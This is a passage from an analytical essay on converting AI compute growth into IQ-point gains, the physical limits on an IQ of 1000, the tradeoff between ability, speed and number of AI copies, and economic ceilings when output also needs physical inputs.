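Critics object that people choose tests that produce such curves. Nobody publishes a test that AI models already pass, and designers make tests hard enough that models won't pass them too soon. The usual reply is that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so the logarithm must be the natural scale.

That is a fair argument for the logarithm, but not for the figure of 50 points. The width of a test's curve depends on how varied its questions are. If half the questions become solvable at around 10²⁴ FLOP and half at around 10²⁸, scores will take more than four orders of magnitude of compute to rise from 10% to 90%, however steep each question's curve is. The calculation also compares whole AI tests with single IQ questions. A proper comparison would require giving the same unpublished questions to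 people and a range of AI models, and nobody seems to have done this well.

The closest attempt gives a lower figure. On the unpublished test used by Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, leading models' IQ scores rose by about 15 to 20 points a year, from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold each year, so each tenfold increase corresponds to about 15 to 20 points, which is below the stated range. Defenders of the higher figure answer that some questions are much easier for AI than for people and others much harder, which slows AI's rise through the human range. They may be right, but this explanation also weakens the claim that IQ measures the same thing in people and machines.

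According to *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), the number of neurons in human brains varies by less than a factor of two. At 50 points per factor of ten, doubling compute adds only 15 points, but people commonly range from about 55 to 145. Most of the difference must come from something other than brain size, such as better wiring or learning. The conversion has to treat these advantages as if they were extra compute, even though a person 50 points above another doesn't have ten times the hardware.

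Other estimates differ widely. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that doubling the computation in a human lifetime of learning would add 30 IQ points, or about 100 points for each tenfold increase. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a preferred estimate of about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 points, for a tenfold increase in effective compute, although this excludes the part of the gain used to run more copies at higher speed. Redwood bases the estimate mainly on exams such as the LSAT, on which GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.

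Redwood Research also made an estimate from brain size. One standard deviation in brain volume is about 12%, so a tenfold increase is about 20 successive increases of 12%. If each adds 0.3 standard deviations of IQ, the total gain is 6 standard deviations, or 90 points. Redwood Research gives this estimate little weight, partly because aging both shrinks the brain and lowers IQ in other ways, which would make size look more important than it is.

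### Is there room for an IQ of 1000?

If each order of magnitude adds 50 IQ points, going from an IQ of 100 to 1000 takes 900/50 = 18 orders of magnitude. The 2026 argument is that chip technology has about 5 left before the Landauer limit and software has, at a guess, not many more than 5. That would leave a shortfall of about 8, so an IQ of 1000 would be very far off. Forethought estimates 6 in chip technology and 12 in software, which add up to the 18 required.

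The two estimates of chip technology differ by only 1 order of magnitude, because both are based on the Landauer limit. The other 7 orders of magnitude between the totals come from software, where both figures are guesses. If we lower Forethought's software figure to about 10, as the slower growth in training compute suggests, its total falls to 16, enough for an IQ of 900. The table starts from an IQ of 100 and shows how much the result depends on the exchange rate.

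| Room in orders of magnitude | 25 points each | 50 points each | 100 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2026 argument, software and chips) | 350 | 600 | 1,100 |
| 12 (Forethought, software) | 400 | 700 | 1,300 |
| 18 (Forethought, software and chips) | 550 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 23 (Forethought, with energy captured on Earth) | 675 | 1,250 | 2,400 |

The results vary more across the range of exchange rates than between the two estimates of the room. Even the lowest figure in the table is far above any human score, so if the conversion is right, there is no ceiling near human ability. The argument still implies a ceiling, since by its estimate an IQ of around 2000 would be physically impossible anywhere in the solar system.

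IQs of 350 and 1000 have no established meaning, because the most common IQ scales rank people against the population. About 1 person in 740 scores above 145, and roughly one person among everyone alive would score above 195. An IQ of 1000 is 60 standard deviations above average, and no population could be large enough to contain such a person. Tests that rate each question by difficulty can in principle go higher, but they would need questions that no human can answer, so researchers could not use people's results to check the scale.

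We can still say that one system solves problems that another can't. But nobody knows how many useful problems would become solvable with each extra 100 points, or whether a single number would still describe such a system.

### Better minds, faster minds and more copies

A developer can use the same improvement to make a system more able, make it run faster, or run more copies of it. On a fixed machine, these uses compete. Under DeepMind's scaling rule, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each copy needs about 3.2 times as much compute to run. Chips that can run a million copies of the larger model could instead run about 3.2 million copies of the smaller one.

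Redwood Research suggests that once AI has taken over AI research, each factor of ten in effective compute would give a mixture of about 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and 1.2 more standard deviations of ability within a profession. It guesses that a company would start with 20,000 copies thinking 50 times as fast as a person, each nearly as good as the best human researchers. With a million times as much effective compute, the company would have 20 million copies thinking 200 times as fast as a person, each about 6 standard deviations better than the best human. Redwood Research says the estimate has very large error bars and that in some fields extra ability might stop helping soon after it passes the human range.

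Copies are most useful when somebody can check the answers. If a system has a 1.2% chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. But on a problem 100 IQ points harder, by the same conversion, each attempt has about a 1 in 530,000 chance, so 100 attempts would almost certainly all fail. A better mind would help far more than additional copies. Identical copies also share their mistakes, so their attempts may not be independent.

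Adding copies to a research team brings diminishing returns as well. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 8 times as fast. Some of the loss comes from researchers duplicating each other's work or waiting for each other's results, and some from a fixed supply of chips for experiments. They say they know of no good evidence for how much is lost to duplication and waiting.

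Higher speed avoids much of the first problem, because one researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast has no colleagues to wait for. If speed removed that loss entirely, progress under the same formula would be about 32 times as fast instead of 8. The researcher would still have to wait for experiments.

The limits on how well a mind can think, how fast it can think and how many minds can work together are therefore different. Even if no mind ever becomes much wiser than the wisest person, machines might still do a century of ordinary research in a year.

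### When output also needs physical inputs

More ability might also bring smaller and smaller benefits. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that production needs both intelligence and physical means of acting on the world, and that further intelligence adds nothing once people use their tools as well as possible. For example, a better recipe helps a cook, but someone still has to cook the food.

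Their model combines a physical input P and an intelligence input I into total output Y:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Whitfill and Wu applied the same measure to labour and compute. If σ is below 1 and P stays fixed, output rises toward a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P as I grows without limit.

Kording and Marinescu set σ to 0.6 and τ to 0.2. If both inputs start at 1 and only intelligence grows, output can't exceed 0.2^(−1.5), or about 11. Ten times as much intelligence raises output 4.4-fold, a thousand times as much raises it 10.5-fold, and even a trillion times as much raises it only about 11-fold. In their simulations, wages also rise quickly and then level off if the stock of AI doubles every six months.

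However, the height of this ceiling depends heavily on σ, and nobody has directly measured σ for intelligence and physical inputs. Kording and Marinescu use the value for labour and capital in American factories instead. The table applies their formula, with τ still at 0.2, to other values they consider.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 1,000 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
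| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 154 | About 2 million |
| 1.33 | 6.9 | 487 | None |

With a maximum of 5, superhuman intelligence would have a modest effect on the economy, while a maximum of 2 million would hardly be a limit. The effect also depends on the weight τ, whose value in the paper is illustrative.

Kording and Marinescu support their view with evidence about people and computers. Among the top 3% of earners, for example, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises, and each research advance now takes many more scientists than it used to. This evidence fits diminishing returns, but it comes from differences within the human range and from earlier technology, so it doesn't show where output would level off if machines could do research that people can't.

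The most important assumption is that physical inputs stay fixed. Noah Smith replies on Noahpinion that even if individual intelligence has reached its useful limit, AI systems and robots are capital, so people can build more of them by reinvesting part of what they produce. A company can order more chips and robots from a factory, which it can't do with human workers. He compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. He expects something like another industrial revolution, though he doesn't expect output to "explode to infinity".

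Smith's reply doesn't require intelligence to replace physical inputs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also treats physical capital and thinking as inputs that need each other, but it counts computers and robots as physical capital. If AI helps build more of them, both inputs grow and the maximum rises in proportion to the physical input.

How fast it rises depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with present physical technology and plentiful AI labour, robots that build copies of themselves could double in number in about a year. If the whole physical input doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, and so would the maximum output in Kording and Marinescu's model. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach Forethought's limit for solar power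 on Earth in under 12 years.
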